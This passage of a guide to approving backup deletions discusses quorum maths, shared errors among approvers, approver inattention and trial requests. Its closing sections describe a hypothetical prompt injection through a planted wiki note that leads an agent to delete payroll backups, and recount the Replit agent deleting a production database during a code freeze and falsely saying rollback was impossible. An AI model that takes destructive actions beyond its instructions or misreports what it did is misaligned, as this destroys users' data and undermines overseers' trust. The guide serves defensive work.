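The 5% error rate is only an illustration. If each approver wrongly approved 30% of harmful requests, requiring two approvals would let through 22% of them with three approvers and 85% with ten. The formula is also accurate only if all approvers are equally careful. At the 5% error rate, if one of three approvers agrees to everything, a harmful request needs only one mistaken approval from the other two, and its chance of getting the two required approvals rises from 0.7% to 9.8%.

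### When the first refusal is final

Rubrik discards a request as soon as one approver denies it, so a bad request passes only if the first k people to answer all wrongly approve it, where k is the number of approvals required. If each person independently has a probability p of wrongly approving, the chance of this is p^k. With p at 5%, that is 5% for one approval and 0.25% for two, however large the group. The chance is also 5% in Azure's Privileged Identity Management, where the first answer decides.

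A requester can regain the lost chances by resubmitting the request. If the approvers judge each attempt afresh, the chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − pᵏ)ᵐ. Where one approval is enough, ten attempts bring the chance back to 40%, the same as for one of ten. Where two are needed, ten attempts raise it from 0.25% to about 2.5%. The real chances could be higher, because a requester can use the reasons for each refusal to improve the next request.

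Before answering a request, approvers should search the log for earlier refusals of the same request and speak to whoever refused. If a refusal is final, one overcautious person can block a legitimate deletion until the two sides have talked.

### When approvers make the same mistake

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, point out that failures are rarely independent, which they would have to be for a redundant component to halve the probability of failure, as some program managers believe it does. A backup component usually still helps, but less than it would if failures were independent.

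Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up 39 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance computer shut down after producing a number too big for the system to handle, and the identical backup computer shut down for the same reason. Approvers who all read the same request can also fail together. If the request convincingly describes a working payroll server as retired, it may deceive all of them.

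The beta-factor method is a simple way for reliability engineers to account for shared failures. It attributes a fraction β of each component's failures to a common cause and the rest to chance (ReliaSoft, *The Beta Factor Method*). When the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails at once (PTC, *Beta Factor Model*).

Applied to approvers with p = 5% and β = one half, the method gives a 2.5% chance that the text misleads everyone. Otherwise, each person has a separate 2.5% chance of erring. For two of three, the calculation is:

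$$0.025 + 0.975 \times (3 \times 0.025^2 \times 0.975 + 0.025^3) \approx 0.027$$

The chance of wrongful approval is now about 2.7%, nearly four times the earlier figure. Requiring all three approvals would reduce it only to 2.5%, because extra approvers can't correct an error they all share.

The one-half, like the 5%, is illustrative. If the approvers shared a tenth of their error, the result would be 1.1%, and if they shared all of it, 5%. The method also simplifies how persuasion works, since a misleading request might convince two people and not the third.

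Giving approvers different information reduces shared error more than adding approvers does. Engineers call this functional diversity. Downer describes navy navigators who determine a ship's position both by satellite and by its bearing to landmarks, and trust the result when the two agree. For a backup deletion, one approver could look up the server in the inventory while another calls the team that uses it. Downer warns that different inputs are rarely fully independent, and the team might be relying on the same outdated inventory.

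Approvers can also copy each other's mistakes. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes failures with a common external cause, such as a misleading request, from failures in which one causes the next. An approver who agrees because a colleague already has is an example of the second kind. Each approver should decide before seeing the other votes, and then raise any doubts with the group.

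### Reaching enough approvers

The same formula gives the probability that enough approvers are available, where p is now the probability of reaching each one. If the organization can reach each approver 80% of the time, it can reach both of two approvers 64% of the time, at least two of three 90% of the time, and at least two of five 99% of the time.

| Rule | Wrongful approval, independent errors | Wrongful approval, half the error shared | Enough approvers reachable |
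|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| 1 of 2 | 9.8% | 7.3% | 96% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 2.6% | 64% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 90% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 3.1% | 99% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 94% |
| 2 of 10 | 8.6% | 4.9% | Over 99.9% |

Both columns of errors assume that every approver votes and that a single refusal doesn't block the request. When approvers tend to make the same mistakes, the figures fall for rules that require one approval out of two or two out of ten, because the requester has fewer separate chances to find enough careless approvers.

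Requiring approval from two of three approvers is a sensible choice for deleting important backups, since nearly everyone can be reached if the request stays open for a week. Two of five may suit recovery access better, because recovery is more urgent.

The count should include only people who can approve the request. Suppose two of three people must approve, and each is available 80% of the time. If the requester is one of the three, both of the others must approve, and the chance that enough approvers are available falls from 90% to 64%. In Commvault, the approvers are by default the members of the "master" group. If a member asks to delete something and the group has no other approver, Commvault emails the requester, asking them to add members and resubmit the request. Someone else should choose the new members, because the requester could pick a lenient approver.

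Approvers' absences aren't independent, because a public holiday or a failure of the sign-in system can make the whole group unreachable at once. The organization should also check that its approvers don't all take the same week off.

A deputy should replace an absent approver instead of joining the group permanently. If one approval is enough and both the main approver and the deputy can answer every request, even after the other has refused it, the chance of wrongful approval is 9.8%. The chance stays at 5% if the deputy answers only when the main approver is away, and the organization can still reach one of them 96% of the time.

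### Sagan's argument that adding people can reduce security

All these calculations treat p as fixed, but people may become less careful when they know others are checking too. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, made this argument about nuclear facilities, where officials responded to the September 11, 2001 attacks by deploying more guards. He warned that extra guards could make a site less secure, and gave three reasons.

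Sagan's first reason was that an added component can cause a failure that disables all the others. An extra aircraft engine helps if another engine stops, but it could also explode and destroy the rest. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints the passage, in which Sagan assumes for illustration that 40% of engine failures destroy the remaining engines. He reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis to conclude that its 777 would be safer with two engines than with three or more.

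Downer's simpler version shows how this can happen. Suppose each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, and the aircraft can fly on a single engine. The chance of disaster is then about 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four. An extra approver adds a similar risk if that person's account can do serious damage alone, for example by resetting the other approvers' passwords.

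Sagan called his second reason "social shirking", in which people do less because they expect others to make up for it. In one of his examples, American fighter pilots shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq in 1994. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, writes that the second pilot was supposed to confirm the identification independently but couldn't get a clear view. He reported only that he saw two helicopters, and each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. Two backup approvers could make the same mistake if one confirms that a ticket exists and the other assumes this means somebody has checked the server.

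The third reason was overcompensation, or taking more risk because a safeguard exists. Sagan's example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in its booster rocket. Managers at the company that made the booster had wanted to postpone the launch, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second O-ring, even though the cold had affected both rings. An administrator might likewise check a deletion less carefully because an approver will look at it, while the approver relies on the administrator's knowledge of the server.

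These cases show that the failures Sagan described can happen, but not how often they do. His explanation of the Challenger disaster is also disputed, since other accounts emphasize pressure to launch or NASA's gradual acceptance of known faults. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, adds the case of the Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, but nobody knows whether a smaller group would have found the fault.

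### Replies to Sagan

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepted that guards affect one another but showed how much the result depends on Sagan's assumptions. In Sagan's illustration, one guard alone is 75% effective, and each guard added lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so total effectiveness is zero at six guards. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each guard added, and the total rose far above Sagan's peak and never collapsed. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rose to almost 100%.

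For approvers, the dispute is about how much each person's error rate rises as the group grows. The comparison here is with a single approver who errs 5% of the time. If people in a group of three each err 10% of the time because they rely on each other, requiring two of the three to approve still reduces wrongful approvals, to 2.8%. If they each err 15% of the time, the rate is 6.1%, which is worse than with the single approver. The break-even point is about 13.5%, so requiring two of three stops reducing wrongful approvals if it makes each person nearly three times as careless. This calculation leaves out errors that approvers share, which would lower the break-even point.

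Bunn also pointed out that enlarging a group can give it enough people for a two-person rule. But he thought that hurried expansion could reduce quality, because overworked guards get tired and managers under pressure to recruit may lower their standards. A team rushing to add a third approver may also lower its standards and choose someone who has never used the backup system.

Other replies also questioned whether extra people really provide redundancy. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) reports that Apostolakis doubted that every added guard can perform the required function. That objection applies to an approver who can't tell what a request would delete. Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy.

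Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's three reasons in a computer simulation of a guard force. Shared failures, which he modeled as attackers infiltrating the guards, made security decline after an initial rise. Shirking wasted effort and made the shared failures worse. Overcompensation didn't cause a decline by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltration. The simulation works out the consequences of Sagan's ideas but isn't evidence that real guards behave this way. Experiments on second checkers in other fields are a better guide to how much less careful people become.

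### Who should approve

An approver must be able to judge the deletion, as NIST requires of both people in its control for backups. One practical way to test a candidate is to name a server and ask what it does, when its last good backup ran and how long policy requires its data to be kept. A candidate who has to ask the requester for the answers isn't ready to approve that person's requests.

The approver shouldn't work for the requester, because it is hard to refuse a manager. Two people under the same manager may also both want the request approved, for example because they were told to cut storage costs. Downer notes that research on pilots and co-pilots has linked certain authority relationships to safer practice. Pilots work side by side, so the findings may apply only partly to people who approve requests remotely.

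One approver from the backup team and one from the department that owns the data make a good pair, since the first understands the system and the second knows whether anybody still needs the data. But under a plain quorum, any two members of the group can approve a request, so both approvals can come from the backup team if it has two people in the group. The organization therefore needs a written rule requiring one approval from each team and a regular check of the log to confirm that people follow it.

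**Devices and credentials.** Each approver needs their own account, phone and computer, and none should be able to reset another's password. Separate equipment can still share a weakness, such as one identity provider that handles everyone's sign-in. NIST similarly warns that two telephone providers may use the same physical lines. It also notes that the distance between two storage sites matters less against hostile attacks than against other threats. Having approvers in different cities adds no protection against a thief if one administrator controls both accounts.

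Approvers can also share a weakness if the same person sets up all their accounts. On a Lockheed L-1011 airliner, the same maintenance staff worked on all three engines and left the oil seals off each one. According to Downer, airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft across wide oceans must have different people do the same job on each engine. An organization can similarly split the setup of approvers' login devices between two administrators, so that one person's mistake or dishonesty doesn't affect every device.

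Rotating approvers makes collusion harder, but those who are off duty should leave the approver group. Suppose there are six trained approvers, with three on duty and two approvals required. On the original assumptions, the chance of wrongful approval is 0.7% if only the three on duty are in the group and 3.3% if all six are. Changing the group may itself need approval or a waiting period, so monthly or quarterly rotation is more practical than daily rotation.

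### Options for a small team

Two administrators can approve each other's requests, but not while one of them is away. Norman observes that dedicated workers defeat security measures that stop them from doing their jobs. In a two-person team, an administrator going on holiday could leave a password with the other, who could then both make and approve requests.

A third approver from outside the team removes much of that temptation. Candidates include the head of finance, an administrator at a sister company and an outside IT provider. A provider that already runs the backup server is a poor choice, because someone who broke into its systems might be able to both make and approve requests.

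The organization should settle these points with an outside approver in advance:

- which named people may approve, and how quickly they will answer
- a telephone number for the requester that doesn't come from the request
- view-only access to the vault and a copy of the retention policy
- an account that can't request deletions or change the approver group
- who takes over when the contract ends or the person leaves

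Someone who works alone won't catch their own mistakes by approving requests from a separate account, but a second person might. Even a head of finance with little technical knowledge can ask why the company no longer needs its payroll backups. If nobody suitable is available, locking the backups for their full retention period is safer than appointing an approver who will agree to everything.

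## Finding out whether approvers examine requests

No published study appears to have measured how often people who approve backup deletions catch a bad request. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who check circuit boards, medicines, flight instruments and computer commands. An organization can use this evidence to decide what to worry about, but it can learn how its own approvers behave only by testing them.

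Backup requests have several features that affect how well these results carry over, and no available experiment combines them all. The approver acts after the requester and usually reads the requester's explanation first. Requests may arrive only every couple of days, and nearly all are legitimate.

### Checking after someone else

People may put less effort into a check if they trust whoever did the work before them. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products, one after the other. Participants who checked second saw that the first person made almost no mistakes. They checked less and less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone. Psychologists call this social loafing, and Sagan called it social shirking.

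The order of work is close to that of a backup approval. An approver who has seen an administrator submit 50 correct requests has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. The main difference is pace, because the participants checked many items in one session.

*Lean back or lean in?* also reports a test in which 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. One group worked alone, and the other received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The marks were complete in the first three rounds, but in the last round five of the 24 defects had no mark. People checking after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for people working alone.

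Both groups looked at almost the entire surface of the boards, took their time and rated their own effort as high. The researchers suspect that the group with the robot looked just as much but paid less attention to what they saw. An approver could likewise open every page of a request, spend several minutes on it and still miss a problem.

Individual feedback may prevent some of this. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the job of watching an automated system found 25% fewer failures than people who did it alone, and a team's combined result was no better than one person's. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they did about as well as people working alone, and having a team became an advantage. An organization with several approvers should therefore give each of them feedback on their own performance and tell them in advance that they will receive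 it.

### When the second person already has the answer

In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. For 3,563 of those doses, hospital policy required an independent check by a second nurse. This is what the observers saw:

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Second nurse heard at least part of the answer first | 3,296 | 92.5% |
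| Incomplete or missing | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses almost always involved a colleague, but double-checking made no measurable difference to the error rate, which was about 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one. The rates are high partly because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. There was still no significant benefit after adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and working conditions.

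These checks took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, much longer than a quick signature. The policy was also detailed, with a flow chart of each nurse's role and an explicit rule against telling the other nurse what to expect. An organization shouldn't assume that approvers will check independently just because its backup policy requires it.

A double check was optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses did one for 416 of them. The error rate was 29 per 100 with a double check and 37 without, a significant difference. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, so they may have been asking when they were unsure. But the doses were not assigned at random, so something else about the doses or nurses could explain the difference.

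The Sydney figures include too few independent checks to judge whether such checks work, and they don't show that a second person is useless. In a simulation with planted errors, most pairs of nurses missed the errors whether they were told to double-check or single-check, but 7 of 21 double-checking pairs found them, compared with 2 of 22 single-checking pairs.

An ordinary backup approval resembles the kind of check that didn't help in Sydney. The request includes the server's name and the reason for deleting its backups, so the approver knows what they are supposed to find before looking anything up. The approver may also see nothing except the request, whereas a nurse has the medicine in front of them.

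People can follow a wrong answer even when the right one is on the same screen. *Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 144 students used a simple flight simulator, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid told them which button to press, and six times it was wrong. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments next to it were always accurate, but on average they followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

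Pairs did no better than individuals, as *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) also reported. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Participants whose training explained how people come to rely too much on such aids followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 on average compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

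The students had to steer with a joystick at the same time, and the second member of each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve. A backup approver can take an hour over a request. Even so, the experiment suggests that a reminder to "verify before approving" on the approval screen may achieve little. It would be more useful to go through real requests that misled someone and show approvers where they could have found the correct information.

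### Why rare problems are easy to miss

People are worse at noticing something when it seldom appears. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave participants 300 emails in a simulated office job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages and were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. The size of the effect is uncertain because the sample was only 33 students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019), and someone in the 1% group would have received about three attacks.

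The same pattern appears when people search pictures for a target. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the hit rate, corrected for false alarms, was 58% when half the pictures contained a target and 40% when a tenth did.

Sarno and Neider (2021) concluded in *So Many Phish, So Little Time* that both a heavy email load and a low rate of attacks can affect people's judgments. Their participants recognized phishing emails little better than chance but were overconfident about it. Asking approvers how carefully they check requests is therefore a poor way to find out whether they examine them.

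Backup approvers may see even fewer bad requests. If a team makes ten requests a month and one in 100 is bad, approvers will see a bad one about every ten months. They have more time for each request than someone sorting email, which should help, but they get almost no practice at refusing.

### Approving commands from an AI agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

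Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command.

The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not be the only reason for the difference, because people who click through prompts quickly also reach their fiftieth sooner.

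This is the most direct measurement of people approving dangerous commands, but there are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to backups. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so none of their own data was at risk. They saw many prompts in quick succession, whereas a backup approver might see one every two days. They also supervised their own sessions rather than judging a colleague's request. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was replacing these prompts with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

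If backup approvers were that inattentive, each would let through 86% of bad requests, and a quorum could let through even more. If their errors were independent, requiring two approvals from three people would let through 95%, while requiring both of two people to approve would let through 75%. Improving how approvers check requests would help far more than changing the quorum.

Sign-in prompts have a related weakness. A thief with a password can keep sending prompts to the owner's phone until the owner accepts one. Microsoft's sign-in app counters this with number matching, which makes the user type a number shown on the sign-in screen. An owner who didn't start the sign-in can't see the number.

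Number matching works because the number isn't in the prompt, unlike the ticket number that NetBackup approvers type. An organization could instead ask its approvers to enter something they must look up in the vault, such as the date of the server's last good backup. This would make them open the right record, though they could still misread it.

### When requests pile up

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague can review before the change enters the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company where the number of pull requests rose after a "2x mandate". The share that received at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers did not become faster, and the company kept up by letting more changes skip human review.

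Code quality did not visibly collapse. The company accepted about the same share of pull requests as before, and developers who submitted AI-written changes were no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. But faults in a program often show up soon after release, whereas a wrongly deleted backup may go unnoticed until someone needs to restore from it, perhaps years later.

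*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that high-volume contributors also received less review in the open-source AI projects it examined. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For the contributors who submitted the most, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These figures count reviews and don't measure whether the reviewers understood the changes.

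Backup products can make approval compulsory, so a busy team can't skip it as these programmers did. The team would more likely approve requests faster, approve them in bulk or ask to exempt an account. Giving approvers an AI assistant may not ease the pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed programmers and found no link between using AI for reviews and having less difficulty with the volume of reviews.

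### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping

An approver who agrees to 99% of requests may be careless, or 99% of the requests may be fine. If b is the share of requests that are bad, c the share of bad requests the approver refuses, and f the share of good requests the approver refuses by mistake, then:

$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - bc - (1-b)f$$

Suppose that 1% of requests are bad and that neither of two approvers ever refuses a good one. The careful approver refuses 90% of bad requests and the careless one refuses 10%. Over a year with 120 requests, the expected results are:

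| | Careful approver | Careless approver |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Expected refusals | About 1.1 | About 0.1 |
| Chance of refusing nothing all year | 34% | 89% |

The careful approver is nine times as likely to stop a bad request, but still has a one-in-three chance of finishing the year with a 100% approval rate. An organization can therefore learn almost nothing from the rate about which kind of approver it has.

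Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Anthropic treats the low figure for prompts as a sign that many users click by reflex. The higher figure for plans shows that users will refuse some things, but they can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger. The planted command is much stronger evidence, because everyone should have refused it.

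A low approval rate doesn't prove that approvers examine requests carefully. An approver might send back a third of requests because the ticket number is missing and never look at the server. The log may also fail to show careful review, for example when an approver phones with a question and the requester then withdraws the request. Whoever reviews the log should count corrected and withdrawn requests as well as refusals.

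### Measures from the approval log

Several measures together give a better picture than the approval rate alone, although each can have an innocent explanation:

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, corrections and withdrawals | None in several years | Few requests, nearly all of them good |
| Time between opening and answering a request | Too short to look up the server | The approver had already discussed it by phone |
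| Questions to the requester | None, even about vague requests | The approver found the answers elsewhere |
| Bulk approvals | Many unrelated requests approved in the same minute | The approver had checked them earlier from a list |
| Visits to the vault or inventory | None before most approvals | The approver asked the server's owner |

An organization needs to know how long a real check takes before it can judge approvers' decision times. Someone who knows the system can time the full check on five old requests. If it takes three minutes and half the approvals come within 20 seconds of the approver opening the request, those approvers probably aren't doing the full check.

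Many logs may record only when the request arrived and when the approver answered. A two-hour gap could then mean that the approver investigated for two hours or was doing something else, so only very short gaps are informative. Even time spent checking doesn't show that the check was effective, since the nurses in Sydney and the people checking after the robot spent plenty of time on ineffective checks.

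Veeam allows bulk approvals, which deserve a closer look. For each batch, a manager can ask the approver how they checked the least familiar server.

A team with ten requests a month can also have someone recheck every approved request. This person should start with only the server's name and the type of operation, use the inventory and the retention policy to decide whether the operation was right, and then read the requester's explanation. Weekly rechecks would catch some mistakes while soft delete can still reverse them.

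Repeating the check shows whether harmful requests are getting through. If there have been no harmful requests, an organization has to submit some as tests to find out whether approvers would stop them.

### Running trial requests

A trial request looks like an ordinary request but contains a deliberate fault that a careful approver could find. Approvers should know that trials happen but not when. Secret trials could damage their trust in the organization, and a trial on an announced date would only measure how carefully they check that day.

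1. Tell all approvers that some requests will contain a planted fault, and explain what the organization will do with the results.
2. Create a decoy server with backups that nobody needs, a believable name, an owner and an entry in the inventory. In Rubrik and Cohesity the deletion runs as soon as enough people approve it, so the target has to be disposable.
3. Write down the fault, where an approver could discover it and what will count as catching it. Give this record to someone outside the backup team before submitting the request. Otherwise a malicious insider could explain away a real attempt as a trial.
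4. Have one of the usual requesters submit it in the usual way, on a day when other requests are likely.
5. Count it as caught if the approver refuses because of the fault or asks about it. A refusal for an unrelated reason doesn't count.
6. Tell the approver the result the same day, and show them where the fault was visible.
7. Record how many legitimate requests approvers refused in the same period. Someone who refuses everything would pass every trial.

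In Azure, the requester shouldn't use the role that an approved trial gives them, and someone should remove it immediately.

Approvers must treat a suspicious request as real until the person holding the record confirms that it is a trial. If they assume that suspicious requests are trials, the trials will make a real attack easier.

The choice of fault can determine the result. Fosshage, in *The Effect of Job Performance Aids on Quality Assurance*, had 24 novice observers watch someone assemble Lego models and report mistakes. He had planned 14 faults. Observers caught some every time, such as pieces in the wrong arrangement, but only 8% noticed one piece with the wrong markings. A checklist describing the types of fault made only a limited difference.

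A server name with one wrong digit is the backup equivalent of the wrong marking. If every trial names an obviously important server, approvers will score well and still miss the subtle cases. A set of trials could include these faults:

| Planted fault | How an approver could find it | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| The name differs by one digit from that of the retired server | Comparing it with the inventory | An honest mistake |
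| The request calls a running server "retired" | Asking its owner, or checking its latest backup | An insider's false reason |
| The request describes a retention cut as an increase | Comparing the old and new settings | A mistake or a false reason |
| The named requester did not make the request | Telephoning that person | A stolen credential |

For the last of these, the named requester has to agree in advance to let someone else submit the request from their account under supervision, and to deny making it when the approver calls.

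Trials also make faulty requests more common. In the team with 120 requests a year, of which about one is faulty, adding a trial each month would raise the share of faulty requests from 1% to 10%. If the results of the experiments on rare targets apply here, approvers should become more alert. Their score would then overstate how well they examined requests before the trials began, and they might become less alert again if the trials stopped.

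### What five trials can prove

An approver who catches the fault in all five of their first trials may still miss almost half of all bad requests. Someone who catches a fraction q of faulty requests has a probability of q⁵ of catching five in a row. If q is 55%, that probability is 0.55⁵, or about 5%, so five successes can't rule out a catch rate that low at the usual 95% level of confidence.

With n trials and no misses, the lowest catch rate that remains plausible by this standard is:

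$$q_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials, all caught | The true catch rate could be as low as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 12 | 78% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

If the approver misses one of the five, the result is much weaker, because the true catch rate could be as low as 34%. The calculation assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the bad requests the approver might receive, which nobody can guarantee.

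Confirming the 5% error rate used earlier to compare quorums would take 59 trials without a miss, or almost five years at one trial a month. Combining the results of several approvers would be quicker, but the average could look good even if one of them approves everything.

Small samples are just as weak for measuring improvement. Suppose approvers catch two of five faults before a training course and four of five afterwards. If the course had no effect and approvers still caught six of the ten faults, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the course's favor about 26% of the time.

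A few trials are much better at exposing a serious problem. An approver who caught 95% of bad requests would miss three or more out of five in only about one of every 900 sets of five trials. If someone misses three, the organization doesn't need more trials before it acts. It should ask what the approver looked at each time, because the cause may be a missing permission to view the vault or an outdated inventory rather than carelessness.

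## Handling requests written by an AI agent

When a person gives a vague reason for deleting backups, the approver can take the vagueness as a sign that nobody has checked the facts. An AI agent's request often lacks that sign, because a language model can write a clear and specific reason whether or not it is true.

An agent might ask to delete the 60 oldest of the payroll server's 90 recovery points because "storage is full and these copies are duplicates". The request sounds like ordinary maintenance, but the reason could be false even if it matches the information the agent has.

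### How a sincere reason can be false

The agent may have mistaken the 60 recovery points for copies of one another because they have the same server name and almost the same size, although each holds a different day's payroll data. It may also have measured the free space on the wrong disk. The agent at PocketOS made a similar mistake when it took a production volume for a staging one. An approver could catch either mistake by checking the dates of the recovery points and the free space on the storage that holds them.

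An agent can also have its facts right and exceed its authority. Suppose an administrator tells it to get a nightly backup running again after it failed because the storage was full. The agent finds that a second site holds an identical copy of each of the 60 recovery points, so it asks to delete the local ones as duplicates. This implies that the company doesn't need both copies, which is false if its policy requires copies in two places. Comparing the files wouldn't reveal the problem, because they are identical. The approver has to read the policy and ask the administrator what the task was.

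An agent may also obey an instruction that an outsider has hidden in a web page, a ticket or a file, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on in the same form, as text. Security specialists call this prompt injection. For example, an attacker who can edit the company's internal wiki might add a note that payroll recovery points older than 30 days are duplicates, and that staff should delete them when storage runs low. The attacker could then fill the storage with junk so that it does run low. An approver who checked the wiki would find the false claim confirmed there. Approvers need a source that the attacker couldn't edit, such as the recovery points themselves or a phone call to the payroll department.

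### What the Replit agent said about recovery

Deletion requests often include a statement about whether the deletion can be undone. Approvers shouldn't rely on that statement when an agent wrote it, as a case from July 2025 shows.

Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, an online programming service. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the agent deleted a production database with 1,206 records of executives and a similar number of company profiles. It had also kept changing code during a freeze, despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

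The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces his post about the result: "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

Lemkin could have checked the agent's statement against Replit's quick-start guide. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that the guide described a rollback as reversing database changes too. SaaStr calls the statement deception, but it also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so ignorance is enough to explain the statement. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin considered both explanations. SaaStr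 also complains that the agent tried to conceal the deletion, which ignorance doesn't explain.

The false statement nearly led SaaStr to give up on data that it could still restore. In a request to delete backups, it would be more dangerous to claim that data can be restored when it can't. For example, an agent might write that soft delete leaves 14 days to reverse the deletion of operational backups of Azure Files shares, which soft delete doesn't cover. The approver should look up the recovery options in the product's documentation and the vault's settings.

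### Whether any reason will do

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes an experiment that seems to show that people will agree to almost anything if the request includes a reason. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a university copying machine and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, others an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), and others a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favor counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

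| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to a small favor | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Agreed to a large favor | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favor was small. When the favor was large, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason. The real reason seemed to help with large favors, but that result was not statistically significant.

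It's hard to say which row is closer to a backup approval. Deleting payroll backups is a serious matter, but a "large" favor in this experiment was one that took more of the granter's time. Approving a deletion takes the approver one click, and other people bear the loss if it was wrong, so a request that is large for the company may still be a small favor for the approver.

The result for small favors is also shaky because each group had 15 or 16 people. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (Gelman, 2024) combined the small and large favors and found that 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason and 50% when given the empty one. The 12.5-percentage-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points, so chance could easily have produced it.

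*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1984) reports similar experiments at copying machines, which did not reproduce the original result. The content of the reason mattered, as fewer people gave way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said "because I feel really sick". Folkes didn't use the original study's exact wording, and Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not".

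The copier experiment is therefore weak evidence that approvers will accept any sentence with "because" in it. An agent's reason usually makes specific claims anyway, and the danger is that the approver won't notice when they are false.

### Explanations attached to wrong answers

Recent experiments on AI explanations test something closer to that danger, because in some trials the AI gives a wrong answer and argues for it.

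In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge either whether a student had passed a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and an AI's prediction, and three-quarters also read an explanation of the prediction. Those who read explanations followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Varying how persuasive the explanations were had no meaningful effect on accuracy either.

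Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately chose people who couldn't check the answers. They showed high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong, and paid a bonus for each correct judgment. Their published rates imply these results for three of the five groups:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
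|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

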